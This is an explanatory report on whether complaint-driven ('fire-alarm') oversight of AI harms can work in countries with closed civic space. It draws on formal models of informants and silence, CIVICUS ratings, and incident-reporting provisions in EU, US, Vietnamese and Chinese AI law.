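# AI oversight that relies on outside complaints, and how it works where civic space is closed

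## Two ways of overseeing, and what closed civic space means

In fire-alarm oversight, the overseer waits for an outsider, such as a victim, journalist, researcher or watchdog group, to report a problem, and then responds. The overseer is whichever body can correct or punish the conduct at issue, such as a regulator, a legislature or a central government. In police-patrol oversight, the overseer inspects, samples or tests whether or not anyone has complained. Political scientists coined the two terms in the 1980s to describe how the United States Congress supervises federal agencies. The terms fit AI well because much of what regulators and the public know about harm from AI comes from outsiders. It is much less clear whether fire-alarm oversight can work in countries that punish outsiders for speaking.

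Police in Detroit, for example, changed how they use facial recognition after three false arrests and one successful lawsuit, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of who answers for AI harms. To police, a wrong match can look much like a right one, because in both cases the software suggests a suspect and officers make an arrest. The suspect knows for certain that the match is wrong, and in Detroit could talk to a lawyer or a reporter and sue the police.

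Suppose the same error happens in Russia. The *2026 State of Civil Society Report* (2026) by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, describes how the authorities there use facial recognition to intercept people who might protest against the war on Ukraine before they do so. Someone the cameras misidentify would be as certain of the mistake as the Detroit suspect was, but it is hard to say whom they could safely tell, because the state runs the cameras and also decides what counts as a legitimate grievance. CIVICUS also reports that Belarus detains people for following Telegram channels it deems extremist, and that Mali's junta prosecutes journalists and activists under offences as broad as "undermining state credibility". A public complaint about police software could easily fall under an offence like that.

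### Police patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz disputed the long-held scholarly view that Congress neglected oversight. They argued that their colleagues had looked for one kind of oversight and missed the other. Congress had given federal agencies wide powers and seemed to spend little effort checking how the agencies used them. Some scholars attributed this apparent neglect to the complexity of modern policy, which legislators could not follow. Others attributed it to a wish to keep the bureaucracy out of politics, or to a committee system too scattered to do the job.

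In the MIT course *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Magazinnik distinguishes two kinds of oversight, police patrols and fire alarms. Police patrols are "centralized, active, and direct", and they are expensive because staff read documents, commission scientific studies, observe agencies in the field and hold hearings. With fire alarms, Congress enables citizens and interest groups to monitor agencies for it by giving them access to information and standing to challenge agency decisions in court, and by making collective action easier. On this account, a legislature that has done all this is still overseeing agencies even when it takes no further action, because it has arranged for others to alert it to problems.

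Legislators may prefer to work this way because it costs them less, since the groups that watch the agencies pay for the watching. It also helps them win votes. McCubbins and Schwartz assumed that members of Congress want re-election, and so want to claim credit and avoid blame. Members can claim credit for helping an aggrieved constituent, but they earn no votes for a patrol that finds nothing wrong. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) similarly contrasts mundane routine monitoring with the headlines that an alarm brings. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) also describe committees and their chairs using oversight to look good to interest groups and voters, often by answering alarms.

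The remaining reason is coverage, and it matters most for AI. A patrol examines only a sample, so it misses violations elsewhere. Worse, statutes often state their goals vaguely, so an inspector may see a violation without recognising it. A complaint avoids both problems because it identifies a particular decision and a person it hurt. Legislators therefore spend their time on the violations that their constituents care about. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) also points out that an agency may behave better in the first place if it expects someone to raise the alarm. If that is right, a country that silences complainants loses this deterrent as well as the information in their complaints.

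The theory seems to describe Congress only in part. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin 2023) finds that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had supposed. *Congress in the Administrative State* (Feinstein 2018) counts a median of 221 critical hearings a year in House committees and 82 in Senate committees. Feinstein also assembled 14,431 agency "infractions" from inspectors' reports, lists of management problems drawn up by Congress's audit office, and newspaper editorials. Some of that material came from official inspection and the rest from the press, so real oversight draws on both methods. Oversight also has some effect, since infractions that led to a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur than similar ones that did not.

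Feinstein's opening example shows how an alarm can lead to routine monitoring. In the summer of 2000, Americans learned that failed Firestone tires had caused more than a hundred deaths, and the three big television networks ran 110 evening news items about it in three months. Congress, unhappy that the road safety agency had not found the defect itself, passed a law requiring manufacturers to send it data on accident claims. The agency was slow to act until a House subcommittee publicly criticised it in 2002. Nine months later the first phase of the system was running, and two years after that it led to its first recall. This suggests that a country without alarms may also be slower to find out where it needs routine monitoring.

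### What the theory takes for granted

Hall and Miler (2008) summarise McCubbins and Schwartz as holding that disaffected interests "will invariably sound a 'fire alarm'". "Invariably" is an exaggeration, but not a wild one in the theory's original setting, because American trade associations and campaign groups can complain about a federal agency at little risk. The theory depends on that freedom, though McCubbins and Schwartz, writing about Congress, had little reason to dwell on it. A repressive government restricts exactly the instruments Magazinnik lists: information, access to courts and collective action.

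Somebody also has to carry the report. Selin's account begins with ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, which in July 2019 exposed a secret Facebook group where Border Patrol agents joked about migrant deaths. A lone witness could hardly have given that story the same reach. Cameron and Gordon, who study alarms aimed at voters, add that the audience must be able to check an alarm at almost no cost. Otherwise the accused can dismiss it as fake, and people will often disregard it. For that reason they put great weight on trusted media and investigative reporting. (Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Who Controls?*, work out formally when a legislator can believe an informant.)

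Governments can weaken these carriers without jailing anyone. Rogers (2025), in *Time, Space and Information*, a study for the intergovernmental body International IDEA, calls the media and civil society groups institutions of "diagonal accountability", which work alongside elections and the formal checks between branches of government. Rogers lists seven legal tactics that elected governments use against them, including capture of media regulators, "foreign agent" laws, defamation suits and the withdrawal of state advertising. These tactics can lead to self-censorship. Rogers cites a survey of televised debates in India over three months that found no criticism of the prime minister's government.

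Finally, the overseer has to want to hear complaints. In McCubbins and Schwartz's theory, elections supply that motive. Even elected overseers do not always want to hear them, however. Feinstein finds that committees deliberately ignore some agency failings when they fear that a hearing would prompt Congress to pass changes they dislike. The subcommittee that pressed the road safety agency over tires also oversaw the Consumer Product Safety Commission, but it held no hearing on the commission that year, even though consumer groups were criticising the commission heavily. A government that faces no real election lacks the motive in the theory, but it may have other reasons to listen, such as wanting to know what its own local officials are hiding.

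### Civic space and how CIVICUS rates it

Civic space is the practical freedom to associate, assemble, speak and publish without being punished for it. The most widely used ratings come from the CIVICUS Monitor, a research partnership that CIVICUS runs with more than 20 civil society organisations. CIVICUS Monitor's *Methodology* defines civic space as respect "in policy, law and practice" for the freedoms of association, expression and peaceful assembly, together with how far the state protects them. The Monitor scores 198 countries and territories from 1 (entirely restricted) to 100 (unrestricted) and uses the scores to sort them into five bands: open, narrowed, obstructed, repressed and closed. In a closed country, the authorities routinely silence or punish independent groups and critics.

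The score combines outside indices from Freedom House on association, the V-Dem project on peaceful assembly, and Reporters Without Borders on freedom of expression. Researchers also code narrative reports from national and international groups, and CIVICUS and its partners add their own assessments. Because the score already includes the Reporters Without Borders indicator, a low place in its press freedom ranking does not independently confirm a "closed" rating.

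The Monitor's country updates often rest on information from local civil society bodies, so the Monitor is itself partly a fire-alarm system. It identified 3,120 violations of civic freedoms in the year to October 2025, but it warns that its list of top violations reflects the tactics documented most often, which are not necessarily those that affect the most people. A country with nobody left to document abuses could show few violations in such a count. The ratings are a better guide than the incident count because they also use outside indices and expert judgements, which offset this problem. However, each rating band is broad, and conditions vary considerably within it.

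CIVICUS Monitor's *Global Findings 2026* (2026), the newest edition, rates 87 countries and territories as repressed or closed, the two worst bands. That is over 20 more than in 2018. It also downgrades 12. The best population figures are in CIVICUS Monitor's *In Numbers*, from the 2025 edition, which rated 39 places open and 83 repressed or closed, which leaves 76 in the two middle bands, narrowed and obstructed. Of the world's people, 73% lived in repressed or closed places. Almost 31% lived in closed ones, so about 42% lived in repressed ones. Another 7.2% lived in open or narrowed places, and the remaining fifth or so lived in obstructed ones.

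That edition moved Burundi, Sudan and Oman into the closed band and downgraded the United States, France, Germany and Italy to obstructed. The Detroit case therefore comes from a country now in the middle of the scale, and the difference between "free" and "closed" countries is a difference of degree.

### The vocabulary of AI harm

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to actual harm. Some databases also count near misses. Incident reports can reach an overseer by several routes, which fail in different ways.

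A self-report comes from a system's developer or its deployer, the organisation that uses it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that the major regulations and standards give these organisations the main responsibility for monitoring. Developers and deployers hold the operational data, but they have the most to lose from being candid. Public incident databases and market regulators follow media reports and public disclosures across the industry, so they can easily miss a harm that no newspaper covers.

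A complaint mechanism is any standing procedure that lets affected people report a problem and ask for a remedy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that reporting systems in other fields variously require or permit reports from manufacturers, practitioners, users or anyone affected, and that some accept anonymous or confidential reports. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that under the European Union's AI Act, citizens' complaints and whistleblowers' reports supplement what companies must disclose.

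An overseer can receive complaints without learning from them, even when people are not afraid to speak. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) traced how one municipality handles a complaint about its algorithm. Staff sort complaints by department and pass each one to the caseworker responsible for that case. According to the documentation, nobody tracked error metrics, so the city may be settling complaints one at a time without noticing that the same fault lies behind many of them.

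External red-teaming is adversarial testing of an AI system by people who do not work for its developer. They try to make the system misbehave rather than wait for it to harm someone. It falls between the two kinds of oversight because the testers look for problems, as a patrol does, but unless the overseer has hired them, their findings reach the overseer as an alarm and they face the same risks as any other complainant.

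### The claim in a strong and a weak form

People who say that fire-alarm oversight fails in closed civic space could mean two things. The stronger claim is that complaints there yield nothing useful, because victims keep quiet, nobody passes on their reports, or the overseer ignores the reports it receives. On this view, an overseer in a closed country would know no less about AI harm if it shut down every complaint channel.

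The weak form is that reports arrive but are a biased sample. Reports that embarrass a private company or a minor official get through more easily than reports that embarrass the leadership, and people with little to lose or good connections report more than others. An overseer could respond sensibly to each report and still be badly wrong about the overall pattern of harm.

The strong and weak forms need different evidence. A single channel in a closed country that regularly tells the authorities about harms they did not know of, and leads them to act, would refute the strong form. It would not refute the weak form, which is about which harms are missing. The weak form also needs a fair baseline, because alarms are biased in free countries too. Cameron and Gordon describe a model by the economist Canice Prendergast in which an agency's clients complain when it refuses them a benefit but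 never when it grants one by mistake. An algorithm that wrongly stops welfare payments will draw complaints anywhere, while one that overpays will draw very few. The weak form is interesting only if repression adds its own bias to this one.

How a closed state treats complaints will depend largely on who deployed the system. It might well welcome complaints about a delivery company's scheduling software but punish complaints about its own cameras. Among incidents where the developer and deployer are both known and are different bodies, *From Incidents to Insights* finds that a government institution was the deployer in 37%, and about a third of those involved the police.

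## What an overseer learns from a complaint and from silence

A complaint is useful only if the overseer can tell whether to believe it. Silence is harder to interpret, because it may mean nothing went wrong, nobody noticed or nobody dared to speak. Political scientists and economists have built formal models of these problems for legislatures, voters and firms. The models don't describe AI, but they help show how repression could make complaints less useful.

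### When an overseer can believe an alarm

*Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) examines how legislators can control officials who know more than they do. A legislator has three ways to find out what an agency is doing. She can monitor it directly, but that defeats part of the purpose of delegating the work. She can ask the agency, which has the information but may not want to share it. Or she can listen to an informed third party, who may have reasons to mislead her. An AI regulator has much the same options. It can inspect the system, read the developer's self-reports or wait for complaints.

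Lupia and McCubbins model the third option as a game. Policies are points on a line from 0 to 1, and each player wants the outcome closest to his or her own ideal point. An agency has proposed a new policy, and the legislator must choose between it and the existing one. She knows where the existing policy lies but not where the proposal lies. An informant, whom the article calls the "fire alarm", knows both. The game has five steps:

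1. Chance fixes the positions, the costs and what the players believe at the start.
2. The informant tells the legislator that the proposal is better or worse for her than the existing policy. This may be a lie.
3. With probability v, a verifier reveals the truth.
4. The legislator decides whether to pay for an inspection of her own.
5. She accepts or rejects the proposal.

An informant whose lie the verifier exposes pays a penalty t, so the expected penalty for lying is t × v.

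A penalty for lying gives the legislator a reason to believe the informant. She cannot be sure that the message is true, but she can rule out lies that would gain the informant less than the expected penalty. Even without a penalty, she can treat the message as true if she is certain that the informant wants the same outcome as she does. She should ignore it if she is certain that the informant wants the opposite outcome and lying carries no penalty.

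A legislator can also learn from actions that take money or effort, because people rarely take them for little gain. In the model, the agency uses resources to make its proposal, so she can infer that the proposal differs noticeably from existing policy. Similar reasoning applies to an informant who sues an agency. Lupia and McCubbins treat the chance of verification as a separate condition, since informants lie less when they expect exposure. Except in extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient, but if none of them holds, the legislator learns nothing from alarms.

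A numerical example in their appendix shows how much a penalty can matter. The legislator's ideal policy is 0.5, the existing policy is 0.2 and the agency's ideal is 0.1. Her payoff is minus the distance between the outcome and her ideal, so the existing policy gives her −0.3. The agency proposes 0.1, which would give her −0.4. But as far as she knows, the proposal could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so she expects −0.25, accepts the proposal and ends up worse off. If making a proposal lowers the agency's payoff by 0.05, she can rule out proposals very close to the existing policy, but she still expects about −0.24 and makes the same mistake.

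Now suppose an informant secretly shares the agency's ideal of 0.1, but the legislator thinks it 80% likely that the informant shares hers. The informant falsely tells her that the proposal is better, which raises her expected payoff to −0.167. She accepts the proposal with more confidence than before but still gets −0.4. Finally, suppose the expected penalty for lying is 0.1. Lying would gain the informant only 0.1, so it is no longer worthwhile. The informant tells the truth, and the legislator keeps the existing policy and gets −0.3.

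The penalty works because it falls only on liars. An offence such as Mali's "undermining state credibility" can cover true and false complaints alike, so it discourages people from speaking without making those who do speak more honest. Repression also weakens verification. Lupia and McCubbins suggest that legislators can create verifiers by encouraging competition between opposed interest groups, each eager to catch the other in a lie, but a government that has closed most independent groups has few such rivals to listen to.

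In *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, a comment on the article, Bawn (1994) accepts its logic but doubts that its main example resembles regulation, because the example places the informants' ideal points between those of Congress and the agency. In practice, Bawn argues, the informants are the winners and losers from a regulation, such as polluters and the people who suffer from pollution, and they usually hold more extreme views than Congress or the agency. Congress knows this. It is likely to be surer of what the Sierra Club, an environmental group, wants from air quality rules than of what the current rules do. So an overseer will rarely hear from someone who wants exactly what it wants, but it can often work out which way an informant leans and allow for that.

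Bawn also interprets the model's differing costs for informants as a difference between organised and unorganised interests. Organised groups have the expertise to understand a proposal and a reputation to protect, while unorganised ones must work to understand it and have no reputation to lose. A digital rights group and a person whom an algorithm has wrongly flagged differ in much the same way. A government that bans the group but still lets individuals petition keeps the informants who find it hardest to show that they are right. Bawn notes that Congress decides how difficult it is to sound an alarm. Other governments do too, so an overseer's ignorance may be partly its own doing.

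### Biased alarms and unverifiable ones

Cameron and Gordon apply similar reasoning to voters who must judge an elected official. In their model, the official chooses between two policies, and the right choice depends on circumstances voters cannot see. Able officials always read the circumstances correctly, while less able ones do so only more than half the time. A "sentinel" sometimes obtains evidence of whether the choice was right. The sentinel may be a neutral observer, a challenger who wants the official's job, or an activist who always favours one of the policies.

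If the voter cannot check what the sentinel says, only a neutral sentinel is useful. A challenger would allege failure whatever the facts, and an activist would always defend the favoured policy, so a sensible voter learns nothing from either. With hard evidence, the voter learns something from all three. Challengers publish all the bad news they can prove and suppress the good news. If officials can also publish proof of their successes, all the available evidence comes out, much as it should in a trial where each side presents its own case. Activists are less helpful even with hard evidence, because an official can adopt the activist's favoured policy and count on the activist to keep quiet if it fails.

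Hard evidence can also change how officials behave, sometimes for the worse. Suppose a less able official is right 60% of the time and has concluded that a new policy is needed. The official will still keep the old policy if a challenger is more than 1.5 times as likely to obtain proof of a mistake under the new policy as under the old one (0.6 divided by 0.4). Cameron and Gordon use this to help explain why American criminal justice policy became harsher between 1990 and 2010 even as crime fell. Crimes by people the courts had treated leniently made dramatic news, while the damage done by long sentences and aggressive policing rarely did. Phone cameras later made police violence much easier to prove, and some of the pressure for harshness eased. An agency that uses an algorithm to detect fraud might similarly tune it to avoid errors that people can prove, even if this increases other errors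 that do more harm.

The overseer can also learn from silence if it knows what the sentinel would have said. Cameron and Gordon's example is an association of civil engineers, which always wants more spending on infrastructure. If even the engineers do not complain about the bridges, the bridges are probably in decent shape. This inference holds only if the engineers are free to complain.

Complaining can also be too easy. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) models clients who complain only when an agency refuses them a benefit. In this model, complaints are informative only if the burden of complaining falls within a certain range. If the burden is too great, nobody complains. If it is too small compared with the possible gain, everyone the agency refuses complains, including people it was right to refuse. In both cases the overseer cannot use complaints to find the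 agency's mistakes. Cameron and Gordon describe a related problem in courts, where a dissenting judge who raises the alarm too often may teach the higher court to ignore it.

In Prendergast's model, officials may give clients what they want just to avoid complaints, even when the complaint system is well designed. The organisation's best response is to ignore some legitimate complaints and inspect more of the cases where nobody complained. This is a reason to use some police patrols even where people can complain freely.

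### The decision to complain

The models so far mostly assume that the informant will speak and ask whether the overseer should listen. Under repression, whether the informant will speak at all is the bigger question. As an illustration, suppose that a person who knows about a harm reports it if

pB > c + qL

where p is the chance that the report leads to a remedy, B is the benefit of the remedy, c is the cost of complaining in time and money, q is the chance of reprisal and L is the loss from reprisal. This is a simplification, since people also complain out of anger or to protect others, but such motives can count as part of the benefit.

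Suppose police software has wrongly matched a man to a suspect, and a remedy is worth 100 to him (all the numbers here are invented). In an open country, he might have a 30% chance of a remedy, a burden of 5 from complaining, and a 1% chance of a reprisal that would do him 500 in harm. His expected benefit is 30 and his expected harm, including the burden, is 10, so he complains. In a closed country, the chance of a remedy might be 10%, the burden still 5, the chance of reprisal 10% and the harm from it 1,000. His expected benefit is then 10 and his expected harm 105, so he keeps quiet.

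He would not complain even if the authorities corrected every reported error, because his expected gain would be 100 and his expected loss 105. With a 10% chance of a remedy, he would complain only if the chance of reprisal fell below 0.5%. If the software belonged to a delivery company, however, he might have a 20% chance of a remedy and only a 0.5% chance of reprisal. His expected gain would then be 20 and his expected loss 10, so he would complain, even in the same closed country. A closed country could therefore have a busy complaint system that receives almost no complaints about the police.

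Whether he complains depends on what he believes about p and q, which may differ from the true chances. A few well-publicised prosecutions could silence many people whom the state would never have punished. Visible remedies could encourage people to complain. Researchers have run field experiments in China on how officials respond to complaints.

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence that fear suppresses reports, and suppresses some kinds more than others. It draws on a phone survey of 2,245 workers at two plants of a garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. In its model, much as in the formula above, a victim weighs the benefit of reporting against the chance of a leak multiplied by the harm from retaliation. The researchers asked some workers directly whether their supervisor had harassed them. For others, the survey software recorded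 two in every ten answers as complaints, whatever the worker said, so a supervisor who saw a complaint could not be sure that the worker had actually complained. The researchers knew how many complaints the software had added and could correct for them.

When asked directly, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment, 1.8% sexual harassment and 9.9% threats. The protected method gave estimates of 5.7%, 7.7% and 13.5%. Direct questions thus picked up only about a quarter of the physical and sexual harassment that the protected method found, but almost three quarters of the threats. If state repression works in a similar way, the worst harms may be the most often missing from the record. The comparison is limited because these workers feared their supervisors rather than the police, and senior managers had asked for the information.

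Acting on a complaint can expose the person who made it. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models an overseer who relies on an informant to find misconduct while the wrongdoer can threaten to retaliate. If the overseer intervenes only when the informant complains, the wrongdoer can infer from an intervention that the informant spoke, and can threaten to retaliate if one occurs. An overseer who responds too readily may therefore stop receiving complaints. This is awkward for regulators, who would normally want to show that complaints get results.

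Waiting for several people to complain would give each of them some cover, but there may be only one victim. Boudreau and colleagues estimate that among production teams with at least one victim of physical harassment, only 14% had two or more, so a rule requiring two complainants would miss most cases. Multiple accusations can also be less reliable than they look. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) presents a preliminary model in which witnesses fear retaliation and a court combines their accusations to decide whether the defendant committed at least one offence. In this model, if conviction brings severe punishment, the accusations can become almost uninformative while offences remain frequent.

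### What silence is worth

An overseer can work out how much to learn from silence with Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose an overseer is responsible for 1,000 AI systems and believes, before hearing anything, that 10% of them cause serious harm. In an open country, 80% of the harmful systems lead to a report that reaches the overseer, and 5% of the harmless ones lead to a false report. In a closed country, the rates are 5% for harmful systems and 1% for harmless ones. These figures are again illustrative, and the reporting rate covers every stage between the harm and the overseer, including the victim's decision to speak.

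| | Open country | Closed country |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful systems with a report | 80 | 5 |
| Harmless systems with a false alarm | 45 | 9 |
| Systems with no report | 875 | 986 |
| Harmful systems among those with no report | 20 | 95 |
| Chance of serious harm, given silence | 2.3% | 9.6% |
| Chance of serious harm, given a report | 64% | 36% |

In the open country, silence lowers the estimated risk from 10% to about 2.3%, so it is fairly good evidence that a system is safe. In the closed country, it lowers the estimate only to about 9.6%, so the overseer learns almost nothing from it. Silence there is not evidence of hidden harm either. To learn more, the overseer needs inspections, tests or experience with the same system elsewhere. An official who interpreted the closed country's silence as if people there reported freely would put the risk at 2.3% and underestimate it by a factor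 of about four.

If each year were independent of the others, it would take about 38 years without complaints in the closed country to lower the estimate as much as one such year does in the open country. The years are unlikely to be independent, because a victim who was afraid to complain last year is probably still afraid this year. That would make even 38 years of silence weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

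In the closed country, complaints keep much more of their value as evidence than silence does. A report there raises the estimate from 10% to 36%, which easily justifies an investigation. The figure depends on who still complains. If danger deters false complaints much more than true ones, so that only 0.1% of harmless systems draw a false alarm, a report raises the estimate to about 85%. This fits Lupia and McCubbins's point about costly action, since someone who takes a serious risk to complain probably has a reason. But if the people who feel safe enough to complain are mostly well-connected people with grudges, the estimate after a report could be below 36%.

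Low reporting rates therefore mean that an overseer who relies on complaints will miss most of the harm, though the complaints that do arrive in closed countries may still be useful. In this example, the closed country's overseer receives complaints about 5 of the 100 harmful systems, and may learn a good deal about those 5.

### Why nobody complained

Sometimes nobody complains because no victim knows about the harm. A job applicant whom a screening model ranks too low may see only a rejection, and cannot tell whether a fair system would have decided differently. Such people never weigh the risks in the formula. This silence also occurs in free countries, and protecting complainants does not prevent it. Repression does not cause it either, though it can remove the researchers who might have noticed the pattern.

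In other cases the victim knows but is afraid to speak, as with the wrongly matched man in the closed country. Repression directly causes this silence. Measures that make reprisal less likely, such as anonymity or the random complaints in the Bangladeshi survey, should bring in more reports. Faster replies or a simpler form will achieve little if fear is the main obstacle.

In the remaining case, the overseer is itself the wrongdoer, as when a security ministry runs a surveillance system and also handles complaints about it. Lupia and McCubbins's models do not cover this case, because their legislator always wants to know the truth. The ministry may already know what its system does and approve of it. It then learns little from a complaint except the name of someone who objects. Silence misleads the public and outside observers more than it misleads the ministry. A better hotline would help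 only if another body received the complaints and could act on them. A central government can sometimes do this when the wrongdoer is a local police force.

Repression can explain why a victim is too frightened to complain and why nobody is able to challenge an overseer, but not why a victim never knew they had been harmed. Blaming repression for all the missing reports in a closed country therefore overstates its effect. In the example above, the closed country's overseer misses 95 of every 100 harmful systems, while the open country's misses 20. Repression could account for the difference of 75 only if the two countries were otherwise alike, and closed countries may also have fewer lawyers, weaker courts or less public information about which AI systems are in use.

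## Which AI rules wait for an outsider to speak

An AI law can have the regulator wait for complaints, require companies to report their own failures, or have the regulator inspect companies. Most laws adopted by December 2026 combine these approaches. Nearly all duties with deadlines fall on companies. Outsiders usually get a right to complain that does not require anyone to act. The table covers the main provisions on reports and complaints.

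| Provision | Kind | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Publication of reports | Protection for the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: complaints | Alarm | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | National authority or the European Commission's AI Office | None | Not required | Whistleblower law, for people who learned of the breach at work |
| EU AI Act: serious incidents | Self-report | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems; providers of the riskiest general-purpose models | National authority or AI Office | Up to 15 days for high-risk systems | Not required | – |
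| California SB 53 | Mainly self-report | Frontier developers; the public may also report | State emergency office | 15 days for developers | Not required | Whistleblower protection for staff |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Self-report | Large frontier developers | State authorities | 72 hours | Not required | General employment law |
| China, generative AI: complaints | Alarm | Users | Provider or authorities | None | Not required | None in the rule |
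| China, generative AI: illegal content | Self-report | Providers | Authorities | Promptly | Not required | – |
| Vietnam AI law: serious incidents | Self-report, but an alarm when users report | Developers, providers, deployers and users | State online portal | 72 hours or five working days for providers and deployers | Not required | None in the AI law |
| Vietnam AI law: complaints | Alarm | Not specified | State agencies | None in the AI law | Not required | None in the AI law |

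### The European Union

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. Article 85 lets "any natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. The complainant need not be a victim, so a campaign group or a rival company can complain. The authority must take the complaint into account, but Article 85 does not oblige it to investigate, reply or give reasons for doing nothing. By contrast, when a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a company, the Office must tell the authority within four months whether it will act, and must give its reasons if it will not.

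Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments expand the AI Office's enforcement role. For the systems it supervises, the Office may inspect a company's premises without first opening a formal investigation, either after a complaint or on its own initiative. A report of a serious incident from "any third party" is also enough for the national authority to suspend a company's test of a system in real-world conditions.

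Article 87 applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches. The directive protects people who learned of a breach through their work, such as engineers and contractors. It doesn't protect someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI system, though in most of the EU that person has little to fear from complaining. Such people have more trouble finding out what happened. Article 86 entitles people harmed by certain decisions to an explanation of the AI system's part in them, so some may learn that they have grounds to complain when they otherwise wouldn't have known.

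Equality bodies and other public authorities that enforce fundamental rights can obtain documents about high-risk systems under Article 77. Since July 2026 they have had to ask the market surveillance authority for them, and it must get them from the company if necessary. If the documents do not show whether a system infringed someone's rights, the body can ask the authority to organise a technical test. An equality body with several similar complaints could use this power to look for a common fault. This would be harder when a police force is itself the provider, because the technical documents then stay on its premises and only security-cleared staff of the market surveillance authority may see them.

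For general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, the Act gives "downstream providers", the companies that build products on another company's model, a specific right to complain. A scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, and the Office may then test the model and request its source code. Like Bawn's organised interests, these informants have expertise and a reputation to protect.

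In July 2026 the EU also postponed many of the duties people might want to complain about. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the changes partly to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the duties for high-risk systems in listed areas, including hiring and policing, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws apply from 2 August 2028.

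According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement affects the part of the Act that defines high-risk systems and sets their requirements. The right to complain is in a different part, and the Act's remaining provisions generally took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. Europeans can therefore complain now, but until December 2027 they will mostly have to allege breaches of the Act's outright bans or its transparency rules. The duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems is also outside the postponed part, but it seems unlikely to have much effect until the rules that define those systems apply.

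When the duty takes effect, it will cover a fairly narrow set of events. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (Agarwal and Nene, 2025, *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*). The 2024 text gives providers up to 15 days to report, but only ten after a death and two after a serious disruption of infrastructure. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, object that the definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. They add that reports go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a duty to combine or publish them.

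### The American states

The American laws rely even more on developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most advanced models. As Mengesha and colleagues explain, the laws cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Neither would cover a false arrest like those in Detroit.

According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York, where the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's law also protects whistleblowers and has the state's Office of Emergency Services accept reports from the public. A researcher who discovered a dangerous failure could therefore report it in California, but only if it was one of the extreme events that the law covers.

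Illinois has moved closer to police-patrol oversight. Its law, signed in July 2026, is the first in any American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. Because they do not depend on complaints, a closed country could in principle copy them without first freeing its press, but it would still need auditors who could safely report bad news.

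### Vietnam, China and Kazakhstan

The CIVICUS Monitor's 2025 edition rated civic space closed in Vietnam and China and repressed in Kazakhstan. Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, is the most detailed of the three countries' rules. *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VGP, 2026) is a full translation by the government's news service.

Under Article 10, oversight of medium- and low-risk systems depends more on reports than oversight of high-risk systems does. Officials inspect high-risk systems periodically or when they see signs of a violation. They monitor medium-risk systems through reports, random samples or independent assessments, and inspect low-risk systems after incidents or complaints, or when they think safety requires it.

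However, providers in Vietnam classify their own systems. If a provider labels a dangerous system "low-risk", the system is left out of periodic inspections, and officials may discover the mistake only if somebody complains. Officials can order the provider to reclassify the system, but they first need a reason to look at it. The EU has a similar weakness, because providers there can decide that a system in an area listed as high-risk is not high-risk, though they face fines if they do this to escape the rules.

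Article 12 requires developers, providers, deployers and users to notify the authorities of serious incidents. Its definition of a serious incident is broader than the EU's because it includes harm to "public order" and events that only risk significant harm. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) explains that, from 1 May 2026, a decree requires providers and deployers to send a first report within 72 hours for urgent incidents or five working days for other serious ones, and a follow-up within 15 days. Earlier drafts set stricter deadlines, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026).

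Vietnam's AI law thus requires users to report but does not protect them when they do. Article 12 gives no role to people harmed by a system they don't use. The law defines an "affected person" separately from a user, and a man misidentified by a police camera would normally be only an affected person. He could still complain, because Article 30 makes the state responsible for settling complaints and denunciations about AI. Vietnam's 2018 Law on Denunciations promises protection to people who denounce wrongdoing, but they depend on the state to provide it. The AI law may not cover the camera anyway, since Article 1 excludes AI used solely for defence, security or cipher purposes.

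Self-reports also depend on outsiders. A company often learns of a harm from the person who suffered it, and concealing an incident is risky only if somebody else might reveal it. Suppose the fine for concealment is $10 million. If there is a 20% chance that a journalist, a former employee or a court case will expose the company, the expected penalty is $2 million. At 2%, it is $200,000, which might be less than the cost of admitting the failure. This calculation applies Lupia and McCubbins's idea of an expected penalty for lying to companies that conceal incidents. A closed country can make up for a lower chance of exposure with larger fines or more inspections, but copying another country's reporting deadline will not be enough.

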